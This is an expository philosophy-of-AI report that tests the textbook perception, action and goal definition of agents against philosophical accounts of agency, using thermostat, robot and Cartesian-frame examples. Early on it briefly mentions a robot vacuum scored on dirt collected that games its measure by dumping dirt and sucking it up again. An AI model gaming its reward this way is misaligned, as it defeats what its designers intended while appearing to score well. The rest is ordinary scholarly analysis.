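# Does the Perception, Action and Goal Model of Agents Capture Agency?

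## The AI definition of an agent and the notions it is tested against

In artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of some goal. Researchers apply the word to robots, chess programs and thermostats, and in the last few years to software that lets a language model search the web, write files and run other programs. Philosophers use the related word "agency" for the capacity to act. They disagree about whether it requires beliefs and intentions, whether a bacterium has it, whether it comes in degrees, and whether a creature could have it without living among others.

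People who build AI systems now use the vocabularies of both AI and philosophy, often without saying when they switch. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper for software engineers, notes that agency "means something rather different in philosophy and ethics". It is hard to judge how different without the exact AI definition, which this report calls the perception, action and goal model.

### The definition and its mathematics

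The usual AI definition of an agent comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) still starts from it. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig define an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and as acting on that environment through actuators. A person's sensors are eyes and ears, and the actuators are hands, legs and voice. A program receives keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and it acts by writing files, sending packets or displaying something on a screen.

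They call the input at one instant a percept, and everything the agent has perceived so far its percept sequence. What an agent does may depend on the whole sequence but on nothing it has not perceived, so a rule that assigns an action to every possible sequence can describe its behaviour. They call this rule the agent function. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from numerical rewards, it is usually called the policy. Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides adapted from the textbook, writes it f : P* → A, where P* is the set of all finite sequences of percepts and A is the set of actions.

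The agent function describes the agent from outside. Russell and Norvig distinguish it from the agent program, which is the code or machinery that carries it out. Two quite different programs can carry out the same function, but they hold that someone who specifies the function has said "more or less everything there is to say about the agent".

The goal appears only in the further definition of a rational agent, as a performance measure, which scores the sequence of states the environment goes through. For each percept sequence, a rational agent picks the action it can expect to score best, given that sequence and any knowledge its designer built in. An agent that scores badly is still an agent. The measure applies to the environment rather than to the agent's own opinion of how things are going, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by deluding itself. A designer usually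 writes the measure, and can write it badly. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner scored by the amount of dirt it collects can do very well by repeatedly dumping the dirt on the floor and sucking it up again.

Reinforcement learning gives all this a mathematical form, the partially observable Markov decision process. It has seven parts, (S, A, Ω, P, Z, R, γ):

- S is the set of states the environment can be in.
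- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
- Ω is the set of observations the agent can receive.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- Z(o | s′, a) is the probability that the agent then observes o.
- R(s, a) is the reward function, which gives a number for taking action a in state s.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and each further step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by it.

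"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives o and may never learn s. It can make up for this by keeping a running estimate of how probable each state is, a belief state, which *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) lists with the transition and observation models, the rewards and the policy as the working parts of the formalism. A policy π maps the history of observations and actions up to now to an action, or to probabilities of actions. Its score is the expected discounted return:

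J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here s₀ and a₀ are the state and action at the first step, s₁ and a₁ are those at the next, and E is the average over all sources of chance, which are the starting state, changes in the environment, the observations and any randomness in the policy. The best policy is the one with the highest J. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes the process as a loop in which the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, the environment returns a new state and a single number as reward, and the cycle repeats. One of the assumptions the paper points out is that time passes in discrete steps.

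The list of seven does not include the agent, which is only the policy π. S, P and Z describe the environment, A and Ω describe the channel between the environment and the agent, and R and γ give the standard of success. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explicitly separates the agent π from the environment μ, with a communication interface as their only contact. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) call the habit of modelling environments in detail and agents hardly at all the "environment spotlight", and they want the field to give it up.

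### A thermostat that meets every clause

A simple thermostat shows how little the definition requires. It reads the temperature T of a room in whole degrees and sets a = 1 (heater on) when T is below 20 and a = 0 (heater off) otherwise. The room loses one degree at each step and gains three if the heater is on, so the next temperature is T′ = T − 1 + 3a. If the room starts at 20, the heater is off and the room cools to 19. The heater then comes on and the room warms to 21, so the heater goes off and the room cools back to 20. This cycle repeats as long as the power stays on.

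Every part of the formalism has a counterpart here. The states are temperatures, the actions are 0 and 1, and the observation is the temperature reading, so nothing is hidden. From temperature T, action a leads to T − 1 + 3a with probability 1. The goal is represented by a reward of −|T − 20| at each step, the negative of the distance from 20 degrees. The rewards then run 0, −1, −1, 0, −1, −1, and so on, and the discounted return is −(γ + γ²)/(1 − γ³), or about −6.3 when γ is 0.9. The policy is very short because it uses only the latest reading from the history.

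No other policy does better than this thermostat's. At each step, the room can only cool by one degree or warm by two. Starting from 20, it must be at 19 or 22 after one step and at 18, 21 or 24 after two. Because the two moves differ by three degrees, the room can be at 20 again only on every third step. On the other steps it must be at least one degree off, and this thermostat never lets it be further off than that. The thermostat could be built from a strip of metal and a switch, yet under this measure it is a rational agent in the textbook's full sense.

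Russell and Norvig call the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems", not a way of dividing the world into agents and non-agents. They say one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 when given 2 + 2, although this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. Roli's slides, by contrast, list the thermostat as an agent, alongside humans and robots.

### How AI's own definitions differ

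Other AI researchers did want a dividing line. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) collected about a dozen definitions then in use and suspected that each had grown out of the examples its proposer had in mind. They objected that Russell and Norvig's definition excludes nothing in computing. If the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, receiving input is sensing, and producing output is acting, then every program is an agent.

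Franklin and Graesser proposed a narrower definition. An autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and its actions affect what it will sense later. The last condition narrows the definition most. It excludes a payroll program that reads hours and prints cheques, because the cheques normally don't affect the program's next input. The program also runs only once and then stops until someone calls it again. A spell checker that runs on request fails for the same reasons, but one that watches a person type and corrects words as they appear might pass. Agency in this sense also depends on the environment, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being an agent in the dark. Thermostats and bacteria still count as agents, which Franklin and Graesser noticed and accepted as a risk of defining anything.

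In 1994, Pattie Maes of MIT defined an agent as a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, dynamic environment (quoted in Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009, *Defining Agency*). Her 1995 definition adds that the system senses and acts autonomously, and that its goals are those it was designed to achieve. Randall Beer, also in 1995, required an agent to have a body and to interact with its environment continuously over the long term, and allowed its goals to be internal or external. Smithers left goals out of his definition that same year. His agents start an interaction with their environment and sustain it as an essential part of their normal functioning.

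The most influential of these attempts is probably that of Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*. They separate a weak notion of agency, which they think few people will dispute, from a stronger one. A system is an agent in the weak sense if it has four properties:

- autonomy: it works without the direct intervention of humans or others, and has some control over its actions and internal state;
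- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language;
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there;
- pro-activeness: it shows goal-directed behaviour by taking the initiative, and does more than respond.

The strong notion adds that researchers conceive of the system, or build it, using concepts that usually apply to people, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. If conceiving of a system in these terms is enough, then whether it is a strong agent depends partly on how the people who study it tend to think about it.

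Wooldridge and Jennings worried that "agent" might become a "noise" term, and their earlier paper, *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages* (1994), shows why the word is hard to define precisely. They first tried defining an agent as something autonomous and rational, in the sense of maximising some valuation, but found that a transistor fits this definition. They then considered restricting the word to "high-level" systems that reason with symbols. This would exclude transistors and thermostats, but also Rodney Brooks's robots, which performed tasks that were impressive for the time without that kind of reasoning.

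Most of the definitions mention autonomy, but the word can mean different things. Wooldridge and Jennings's thermostat would be autonomous in the sense that it runs unattended. Russell and Norvig measure autonomy by how far an agent relies on its own percepts instead of its designer's prior knowledge. The thermostat has practically no autonomy in this sense, because its rule never changes.

Language models have prompted new definitions of an agent. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, compares two companies' definitions. Anthropic defines an agent as a system in which a language model directs its own process and its use of tools. LangChain, which makes software for building such systems, requires only that a language model decide the control flow of an application. A help-desk program whose model only picks between two menus would meet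 LangChain's definition but probably not Anthropic's. Bent proposes that an agent must, at minimum, have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step planning, and keep some record of the environment's state between interactions. In robotics, *Physical AI* (2026) stays closer to Beer and defines a physical agent as a goal-directed, relatively autonomous unit that perceives physical conditions, acts through its body and adjusts its behaviour using feedback from the effects.

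The table below shows the results of applying these wordings to the thermostat and the payroll program. Franklin and Graesser gave the verdicts in their own row and the payroll verdict in the first row.

| Definition | What it asks for beyond input and output | Thermostat | Payroll program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | nothing | agent | agent |
| Maes, 1994 | goals; a complex, dynamic environment | no: one room and one number are hardly complex | unclear |
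| Beer, 1995 | a body; goals; long-term interaction | agent | no |
| Franklin and Graesser | an agenda; outputs that affect later inputs | agent | no |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | autonomy, social ability, reactivity, pro-activeness | no: it has no dealings with other agents | no, or doubtful if it has a user interface |
| Bent | lasting effect; planning in several steps; a persisting record | no: it only reacts | no |

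Three of the definitions count a thermostat as an agent and three do not. Those three reject it for different reasons: one because its environment is too simple, one because there are no other agents around it, and one because it has no plans. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025), which connects the textbook sense of "agent" with the mathematical model of a utility maximiser, cautions that the criteria "are not as precise as they may look". The definitions surveyed here support that caution, since they generally agree that an agent perceives and acts, usually with a goal, but not on what else it needs.

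### Intentional agency and minimal agency

For much of the last seventy years, analytic philosophers used "agent" to mean a being that can act intentionally and for reasons, a notion called intentional agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Agency* traces its modern form to Elizabeth Anscombe in 1957 and Donald Davidson in 1963. On one version, an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description. Suppose someone switches on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. Only switching on the light was intentional, but the person did both things, because they are one event and that event was intentional under the first description. The standard theory of action explains such events by the beliefs, desires and intentions that cause them. This looks too narrow for machines. Most defenders of the theory hold that a being has beliefs and desires only if it has internal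 states that represent the world in the right way, and it is far from obvious whether artificial systems have any. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have such attitudes, which excludes dogs as well as robots. In the book *Agency*, Pacherie (2026) argues that philosophers who begin from intentional action find it difficult to give a positive account of simpler kinds. For example, a warehouse robot that steers round a fallen box is plainly doing something that a rolling stone is not, but philosophers who have only the concept of intentional action have no term for the difference.

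Minimal agency is agency that requires no mental representation. Barandiaran and colleagues start from the description of an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, within an environment. They develop this into conditions on the system's individuality, its part in driving the interaction, and its norms. Their model cases are living cells. A bacterium that swims towards food regulates its own exchanges with its surroundings and so helps to keep itself alive. Its goal is to go on existing, and it can have that goal without representing it. Applied to machines, this notion seems too broad in one way and too narrow in another. It seems too broad because a standard that a single cell can meet doesn't test for planning or reasons, which are much of what people want to know about when they ask whether a software system is an agent. If the standard is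 relaxed so that any regulation towards a set value counts, even a thermostat qualifies. The strict standard is narrow because Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent's activity to help sustain the agent itself. The Stanford entry concludes that artificial systems therefore lack even minimal agency, which would exclude a machine that could plan a week's deliveries for a city.

### What it would be to capture agency

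Not all AI researchers are trying to capture what philosophers mean by agency. Bent avoids the word "agency" because of its philosophical weight, and uses "agenticness" for the degree to which a system has the features that engineers associate with agents. But Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and treat it as a single topic that biology, philosophy, cognitive science and AI all study. When researchers make that kind of claim, it is fair to ask how well the model captures agency. The answer depends on whether "capture" means sorting, expression or explanation.

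A model passes the sorting test if it counts all agents as agents and nothing else. On a liberal reading of "can be viewed as", the perception, action and goal model does badly, since it seems to count calculators and transistors as agents. Russell and Norvig can reply that they never offered the model as a way to sort things, but other people now use the term that way. Bent complains that benchmark designers and policy writers rely on it without agreeing where to draw the line. A harder problem is that the test needs correct answers to compare the model with. Nobody doubts that a person is an agent and a pebble is not, but Barandiaran and colleagues mention less clear cases, such as a bird gliding on the wind and the tremors of a patient with Parkinson's disease. The thermostat is another unclear case. Counting it as an agent is a fault in the model only if there is an independent reason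 to exclude thermostats, and Franklin and Graesser thought there was not.

The expression test is whether the differences that matter to agency can be stated in the model's terms. Suppose a woman sits by the heater in the example, watches the thermometer, and turns the switch on whenever the reading is below 20, because her guest feels the cold. She and the thermostat have the same inputs, policy and score, so if the difference between them matters to agency, the model as described so far cannot express it. A defender can answer that the description was too thin. If the inputs include speech, the two policies differ: when told that the guest has gone home, the woman stops and the thermostat carries on. The defence then depends largely on whether every difference that matters to agency would show up in what a system does given some possible history of inputs. Russell and Norvig assume that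 it would when they remark that the function tells one more or less everything.

To pass the explanation test, the most demanding of the three, a model must identify what makes something an agent. A model that did this would also sort agents from non-agents, whereas a list of all the agents in the world would sort them perfectly but explain nothing. Barandiaran and colleagues object that most AI definitions rest on words like "sensing", "action" and "goal", which need explaining about as much as "agent" does. They want a "generative" definition, which would describe an organisation from which the features of agency follow. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) take up a similar complaint from within reinforcement learning, that the field treats environments thoroughly but has no formal theory of the agent. They look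 for one in evolution and in the thermodynamics of the origin of life. In the thermostat example, a person decided that the switch was part of the agent and the room was not, that a change in a was an action, and that 20 was the target. An explanation of agency would have to identify what settles these matters in a system that is an agent whether or not anyone has modelled it.

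## Where the agent ends and its environment begins

To describe something as a decision process in reinforcement learning, one must first decide what belongs to the agent and what belongs to the environment. In the thermostat example, the agent was the sensor, the rule and the switch, and the environment was the heater and the room. One could just as well count the heater as part of the agent. The actions and transition probabilities would then be different, but the definition allows both descriptions.

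Barandiaran and colleagues think that a definition of agency has to explain the boundary between an agent and its environment. Their individuality condition says that an agent must define its own identity as an individual, and so distinguish itself from its surroundings. Observers can group things however they like, for example by calling a table, a pen, some paper, a computer and a lamp a "workplace". But no force holds these things together, and the collection does nothing to distinguish itself from the rest of the office. Gravity holds a planetary system together, and mechanical links hold a clock together, but they argue that what belongs to the clock "as a clock" still depends on somebody who uses it to tell the time. They think the same of robots, which people usually call agents only because the parts move as one body and the whole performs in a way its designer finds useful.

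This contrast comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote in 1968 that people give an artefact its identity, which lasts only as long as they remember what the thing is. A living thing's identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject". A cell shows how this could work. Its chemical reactions produce the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting chemicals together. Few of the reactions would happen without the others and the membrane, and the membrane would decay if the reactions stopped. The cell's organisation also determines which outside substances can affect it or are necessary to it, so it has an environment of its own, not just whatever an observer finds outside it. A gas in a bottle has none of this, because the bottle sets its limits.

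### The regress argument

Barandiaran and colleagues also argue that leaving the line to observers can't work in the end. Their argument has four steps:

1. Nothing is an agent unless something marks it off from its environment.
2. If a system does not mark itself off, an observer has to do it.
3. The observer is also an agent.
4. So something has to mark off the observer. If the observer doesn't do this alone, a further observer must, and the same question arises about that one.

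Some researchers conclude that an account of agency in which something else marks the agent off from its environment leads to an infinite regress of explanation, and that only a system that marks itself off can stop the regress.

Barandiaran and colleagues' regress argument shows only that some agent must distinguish itself from its environment, but they need to show that every agent must. Suppose an engineer has individuality in Jonas's sense and draws the boundary between a robot and its environment. The robot's individuality comes from the engineer, and the engineer's comes from being a living body, so no further agent is needed. To exclude the robot, Barandiaran and colleagues need a further premise, that borrowed individuality is not enough for agency. They accept this premise, but the regress argument doesn't support it.

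The argument works better against anyone who wants to explain agency in general. If being an agent always depended on another agent drawing the line between it and its environment, the explanation would assume what it was meant to explain. Russell and Norvig's phrase "can be viewed as" comes close to this, because somebody has to do the viewing. A defender could avoid the circularity by saying that some agents draw their own boundaries and then draw those of others, but would have to give up a single account of what makes something an agent.

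Premise 2 is also doubtful. The Moon is separate from the Earth, although it didn't make its own boundary and no observer had to draw one. A boundary can therefore be real even if the system didn't make it. But every pebble, and every grain within it, also has a real boundary, so having one doesn't make something an agent.

A boundary drawn by an observer need not be arbitrary. A boundary around a thermostat and a cat asleep beneath it encloses a system with inputs and outputs, but the only way to predict the outputs is to describe the thermostat and the cat separately. If the boundary encloses only the thermostat, anyone can predict the switch from one temperature reading. Abel and colleagues call the choice of boundary arbitrary as part of their argument that agency depends on a frame of reference, yet they also suggest that predictive or explanatory power could be a principle for choosing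 frames. If so, people who want to predict the same things have reason to draw the same boundary.

Even if a system makes its own boundary, we don't avoid choosing where to draw the line either. Someone who says that a cell marks itself off has chosen production as the relation that decides what belongs to the cell. But a spider produces its web, and the web catches the food from which the spider rebuilds its body. By that standard the web seems to be part of the spider, and a biologist who wants to exclude it needs another criterion.

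### What moving the line changes

Suppose a small robot earns a reward of 1 whenever it moves right and 0 whenever it stays put. Its controller always sends the command "right", but 20% of the time the motor slips and the robot doesn't move. Whether the robot is doing as well as possible depends on whether the motor is part of the agent or part of its environment.

| | Motor inside the agent | Motor in the environment |
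|---|---|---|
| Actions | moving right, staying put | commanding "right", commanding "stop" |
| Policy | moves right with probability 0.8 | always commands "right" |
| Average reward per step | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Best possible average | 1 | 0.8 |
| Verdict | falls short by 0.2 | optimal |

The robot's visible behavior is the same in both columns. With a discount factor of 0.9, the policy's expected return is also the same, at 8, but the best possible return is 10 in the left column and 8 in the right.

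It might seem fairer to compare the robot only with policies that its motor can carry out, and 0.8 would then be the best possible score under both descriptions. But that treats the motor as fixed, and deciding which parts of the robot are fixed is much the same as deciding where the agent ends and its environment begins. A programmer who has to use this motor can only choose commands, and has made the best choice. A company that builds the whole robot could buy a better motor, so it is responsible for the missing 0.2.

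The thermostat was optimal for a similar reason. Its heater could only add three degrees or none, and in the example this limit counted as part of the environment. If the heater is instead part of the agent and an action can be any amount of heat, a policy that adds one degree at every step keeps the room at 20 degrees and scores 0, while the thermostat scores about −6.3.

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that much of the theory of reinforcement learning depends on the line in this way. Programs that learn video games usually shrink the screen image before passing it to a neural network. The shrinking can count as part of the environment or part of the agent, and many learning algorithms run identically either way. But the optimal value function Q*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, will generally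 differ, because s is a full image in one description and a shrunken one in the other. Jiang lists other quantities that depend on the boundary, including the optimal policy, its value, and the Bellman error, which measures how far the value estimate at one step differs from the reward received plus the estimate at the next. The expected return of a fixed policy from the usual starting states does not depend on the boundary, since anyone can run the policy many times and average the results. This is why the robot scores 0.8 in both columns and only the best possible score changes.

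In one of Jiang's examples, two situations, A and B, come up equally often. The only available action gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. A learner can't tell them apart and predicts 0.5 every time. If A and B count as different states, the prediction is wrong in both, and a standard theorem guarantees a return of only −0.5, which is useless because no return can be below 0. If the boundary between agent and environment is drawn so that A and B count as one state, which gives a reward of 1 half the time, the prediction is exactly right and the theorem guarantees 0.5. The learner's average return is 0.5 in either case. Jiang also proves guarantees that hold wherever the boundary is drawn, using only averages over data that the learner could naturally encounter. These proofs still take as given the set of value functions that the learner can represent.

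At one extreme, which Jiang calls "boundary 0", the environment's starting state contains every random number it will use. The optimal policy is then that of an agent who knows every coin toss beforehand. Jiang proves that such a policy can be useless as a model for anyone else, using an example with the same structure as the following game. The game ends with a choice between two doors, one of which hides a prize, and good play earlier on makes the prize more likely to be behind the left door. A player who can see through doors always wins and has no reason to play well earlier, so someone who can't see through doors would learn nothing from copying that player.

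The line between agent and environment can also move with what someone is doing. Abel and colleagues cite an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, recorded by Klein in 1967, of a person wielding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick can count as part of how the person acts and observes. It works rather like a longer arm when they feel their way along a dark corridor with it, but it is an object in the environment when they inspect it for cracks. The same question arises for language-model agents that keep notes in a file. If the file is part of the agent, the agent has a memory that lasts from one session to the next, but if the file is part of the environment, the agent may have no lasting memory and just read a document at the start of each session. Where the line is drawn could decide whether the agent meets Bent's definition, which requires an agent to keep a record between interactions.

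A natural reply to all these cases is that moving the line changes which system we are describing. The controller is one system and the controller with its motor is another, so one can be optimal and the other not without contradiction. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that one could see individuality as different from the other conditions for this reason, and say that their argument doesn't rest on it alone. The reply seems right to me about the numbers, but it doesn't solve the sorting problem, because any region of the world one could draw a line around is now a candidate, and the perception, action and goal model gives no way to choose among them.

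### Agents inside their environments

Some researchers have tried to describe agents without assuming a boundary between agent and environment in advance. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in it. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

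The standard theory describes agents like Alexei. Its purest example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to those that shorter programs can generate, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is not computable, so it can't be one of the environments it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if one AIXI meets another, the true environment is therefore outside the class it considers, and the usual guarantees don't apply. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist", because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. The paper studies a variant, joint AIXI, that predicts its own actions by the same rules as its percepts,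 and reports both positive and negative results.

Without a clear boundary between agent and environment, even easy choices are hard to formalise. Suppose Emmy can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the five, she assigns probability 0 to taking the ten. Calculating what she would get from the ten by ordinary conditional probability then requires dividing 0 by 0. Alexei never has this problem, because his game returns a result for any button he might press.

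Demski and Garrabrant show that logical proof can do worse. A program could search for proofs about what each choice would earn it, take the five if it can prove that the five earns more, and otherwise take the ten. If it found a proof of the sentence "if the program takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0", it would take the five. "It takes the ten" would then be false, and in logic an if-then statement with a false first half is true, so the whole sentence would be true. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a proof of a sentence would make it true, one can prove the sentence itself. So the program, given enough time, finds the proof and takes the five.

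Demski and Garrabrant describe their paper as an informal survey of obstacles. It shows that the clean separation is an idealisation and describes what goes wrong without it, but it doesn't derive a replacement boundary. They single Emmy out from the start, and calling her smaller than her environment already assumes some line between the two. They do point out that the line can be unclear to Emmy herself. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, whether she controls one robot or both depends on how she draws the boundary around "yourself". The same question applies to language models, because companies routinely run many copies of one model.

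### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, allow many lines at once and study how they relate. A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds is a triple (A, E, ·). A is the set of options open to the agent, E is the set of ways the environment can be, and · is a function that takes one of each and gives the world that results. One can write a frame as a table, with the agent's options as rows and the environment's states as columns. With the motor in the environment, the robot's frame looks like this:

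| | Motor grips | Motor slips |
|---|---|---|
| Command "right" | moves | stays |
| Command "stop" | stays | stays |

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the post that opens the original series on the subject, derives a counterpart to outputs from the table rather than starting with them. An agent can ensure something if at least one row has it in every column, and can prevent it if at least one row has it in none. It controls what it can both ensure and prevent. This controller can prevent movement by commanding "stop", but it can't ensure movement, because the motor may slip. Garrabrant and colleagues define an operation called internalizing, which transfers a choice from the environment to the agent. If it transfers the motor's state, the agent's options become pairs such as ("right", grips), which guarantees movement. This larger agent therefore controls whether the robot moves, unlike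 the original controller.

The agent's inputs can be read from the table in a similar way. Suppose someone can carry an umbrella or leave it at home, and it may rain or not. With only these two options, they can't make what they do depend on the weather. Now add two more options, carrying it only if it rains and carrying it only if it doesn't. For any two of the four options, there is now an option that matches one of them in the rain and the other in the dry. The theory defines observing whether it rains as having such options, without referring to a sensor. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* also proves that an agent can't both control and observe the same fact, provided the environment has at least one possible state.

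These results make inputs and outputs depend on the choice of frame, but the theory gives no rule for choosing one. It assumes that an agent can freely choose among its options, which is a large part of what someone might want a theory of agency to explain. The 2021 paper leaves probabilities for later work. Swapping the rows and columns gives another legitimate frame, in which the old environment is the agent. For the robot, the motor would be an agent choosing whether to grip, and the controller's commands would be part of its environment. Anyone who finds that absurd needs a reason from outside the theory. However, Garrabrant and colleagues offer frames as ways of dividing up the world, not as a test for finding the agents in it.

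### Markov blankets

Another approach looks for the line in statistics. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off what is inside it from what is outside: once one knows the blanket's state, learning about the outside gives no further information about the inside. If i stands for the inside, o for the outside and b for the blanket, then

p(i, o | b) = p(i | b) p(o | b)

In a simple model of the thermostat, the sensor reading and the switch position form a blanket. Anyone who knows both learns nothing more about the wiring between them by measuring the room. One can therefore calculate where the blankets are from a list of variables and how they depend on one another, without first deciding which things are agents.

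Markov blankets come from the study of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables depend on each other. They became prominent in debates about living systems and minds through the free energy principle, a mathematical framework developed by Karl Friston and colleagues. It holds that self-organising systems must minimise a quantity called free energy to keep up adaptive exchanges with their environments. In *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue that two ideas have become confused. A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a feature of a scientist's model, while a "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary in the world. The mathematics supports Pearl blankets, but they can't settle where a mind or an organism ends. Friston blankets might, but only with extra metaphysical premises, and the answer would then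 depend mostly on those premises.

Markov blankets are also too common to pick out agents. Suppose the temperature in the street affects the temperature of a wall, which affects the temperature of a room, and nothing else connects the street and the room. The wall is then a Markov blanket for the room, but the room is not an agent. Every variable in a Bayesian network has a blanket, even if it is only the trivial one made up of all the other variables. Bruineberg and colleagues note that researchers have applied the framework to the Earth's climate as well as to living systems. Blankets also depend on the choice of variables, so a model with one variable for the whole wall will have different blankets from a model with one for each brick.

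Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that it is dangerous to draw conclusions about real boundaries from a modelling tool, but they see a continuum between the two readings rather than a sharp division. Another commentary, *There is no “inference within a model”*, argues that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for settling whether the mind extends beyond the head. If there is a continuum, people still need some way to place a given blanket on it. A cell's membrane seems a better candidate for a real boundary than the wall of a room because the cell makes and repairs its membrane, which a room does not do for its wall. That difference is chemical, and a table of probabilities could be the same for both.

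## Acting as opposed to being moved

The line between an agent and its environment also determines which events count as actions. When the robot's motor slipped, staying put was an action if the motor is part of the robot, but something that happened to the robot if the motor is part of the environment. The perception, action and goal model has no other way to tell actions from things that happen to the agent. Every output of the policy counts as an action, because the set A contains whatever the policy can output.

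Outside AI, people distinguish acting from being moved even within a single body. A patient's leg kicks when a doctor taps the knee, but the patient can also make much the same movement on purpose. A modeller who lists "kick" in A has included both the reflex and the deliberate kick. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, mention an even looser usage, in which a river acts on the rocks along its banks by wearing them away. In that sense every interaction is an action, so the distinction between acting and being moved disappears.

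### Energy and statistical influence

Barandiaran and colleagues think that an agent must be a source of activity and not just undergo the effects of outside forces. They call this condition interactional asymmetry and reach their account of it by rejecting two simpler ones.

One proposal, drawn from work by Stuart Kauffman and by Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno, is that a system acts, rather than being moved, when it supplies the energy for what it does. A living cell links chemical reactions that release energy to reactions that need it, so it can do things that would not otherwise happen, such as pumping ions out through its membrane. Nobody would say that the cell acts when water seeps in until it bursts, or when a current carries it across a pond. A firework also carries its own energy, but it does not qualify, because the proposal requires the energy to sustain processes that the system uses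 again.

The counterexample is a gliding bird. The wind supplies nearly all the energy, and the bird steers with slight movements of its wings. It seems right to say that these movements cause the bird to fly towards its target, but then "cause" can't mean "supply the energy". The thermostat is similar, since the warmth of the room bends its metal strip and a power station supplies the energy that heats the room.

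Another proposal identifies the source of an interaction statistically, by measuring how well changes in one system predict later changes in another. If changes inside the system regularly come before changes in its surroundings, the system counts as the source. Barandiaran and colleagues object that such measures usually assume that the statistics stay constant over time and that the relations are close to linear, which is often false. They also compare diving into the sea, which is an action, with falling off a cliff, which is not. Gravity, air resistance and wind dominate both descents, and the two differ physically for only a split second at the start. Statistical measures would probably not detect that difference without a large sample of nearly identical dives and falls.

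Prediction can miss an influence even when the data are perfect, so it is not enough for a defender to answer that the split second is the right place to look and that small samples are a practical problem. One common kind of measure tests whether a system's past improves a forecast of its surroundings beyond what the surroundings' own past provides. In the thermostat example, the temperature fixes the switch position, so anyone who knows the temperature can forecast the next one without looking at the switch. By this measure the switch has no influence on the room, but someone who held it down by hand would see its influence within a step or two.

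### Modulating the coupling

Barandiaran and colleagues' own proposal is weaker than a claim about causes. A system and its environment always affect each other, but an agent can also change the conditions under which they do so. They express this in three equations:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

The symbols have these meanings:

- S is the state of the agent, and E is the state of the environment.
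- dS/dt and dE/dt are the rates at which these states change.
- F and G are the functions that give the two rates, and both depend on S and E.
- Q is the set of conditions and constraints on the coupling, including constraints inside the agent and inside the environment.
- p describes some of these conditions at a given time, and Δp is a change in them.
- H is the function that gives this change from the agent's state.
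- T is the interval of time during which H applies (and has nothing to do with temperature).

The equations for dS/dt and dE/dt have the same form, so agent and environment play the same role in them. The asymmetry is in the equation for Δp, which contains S but not E. Before the dive, the diver is interacting with solid ground. Tensing and extending her legs changes S, which changes p so drastically that she goes from standing to free fall. On a flat beach, the same leg movements would only produce a hop, so the effect of an action depends on Q. The account also covers the bird, because tilting its wing changes how the wind acts on it, regardless of where the energy comes from.

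An agent doesn't have to modulate its coupling with its environment all the time. Barandiaran and colleagues require it to do so systematically and repeatedly, though in an extreme case it may only be able to stop a coupling. A kitten is not acting when its mother pulls it close to keep it warm, even though the warmth is good for it, because the mother controls the contact.

The thermostat seems to meet this requirement too. Its state changes whether the heater is on, which is one of the conditions that determine how the room's temperature changes. Barandiaran and colleagues would still deny that the thermostat is an agent, because it doesn't produce or maintain itself.

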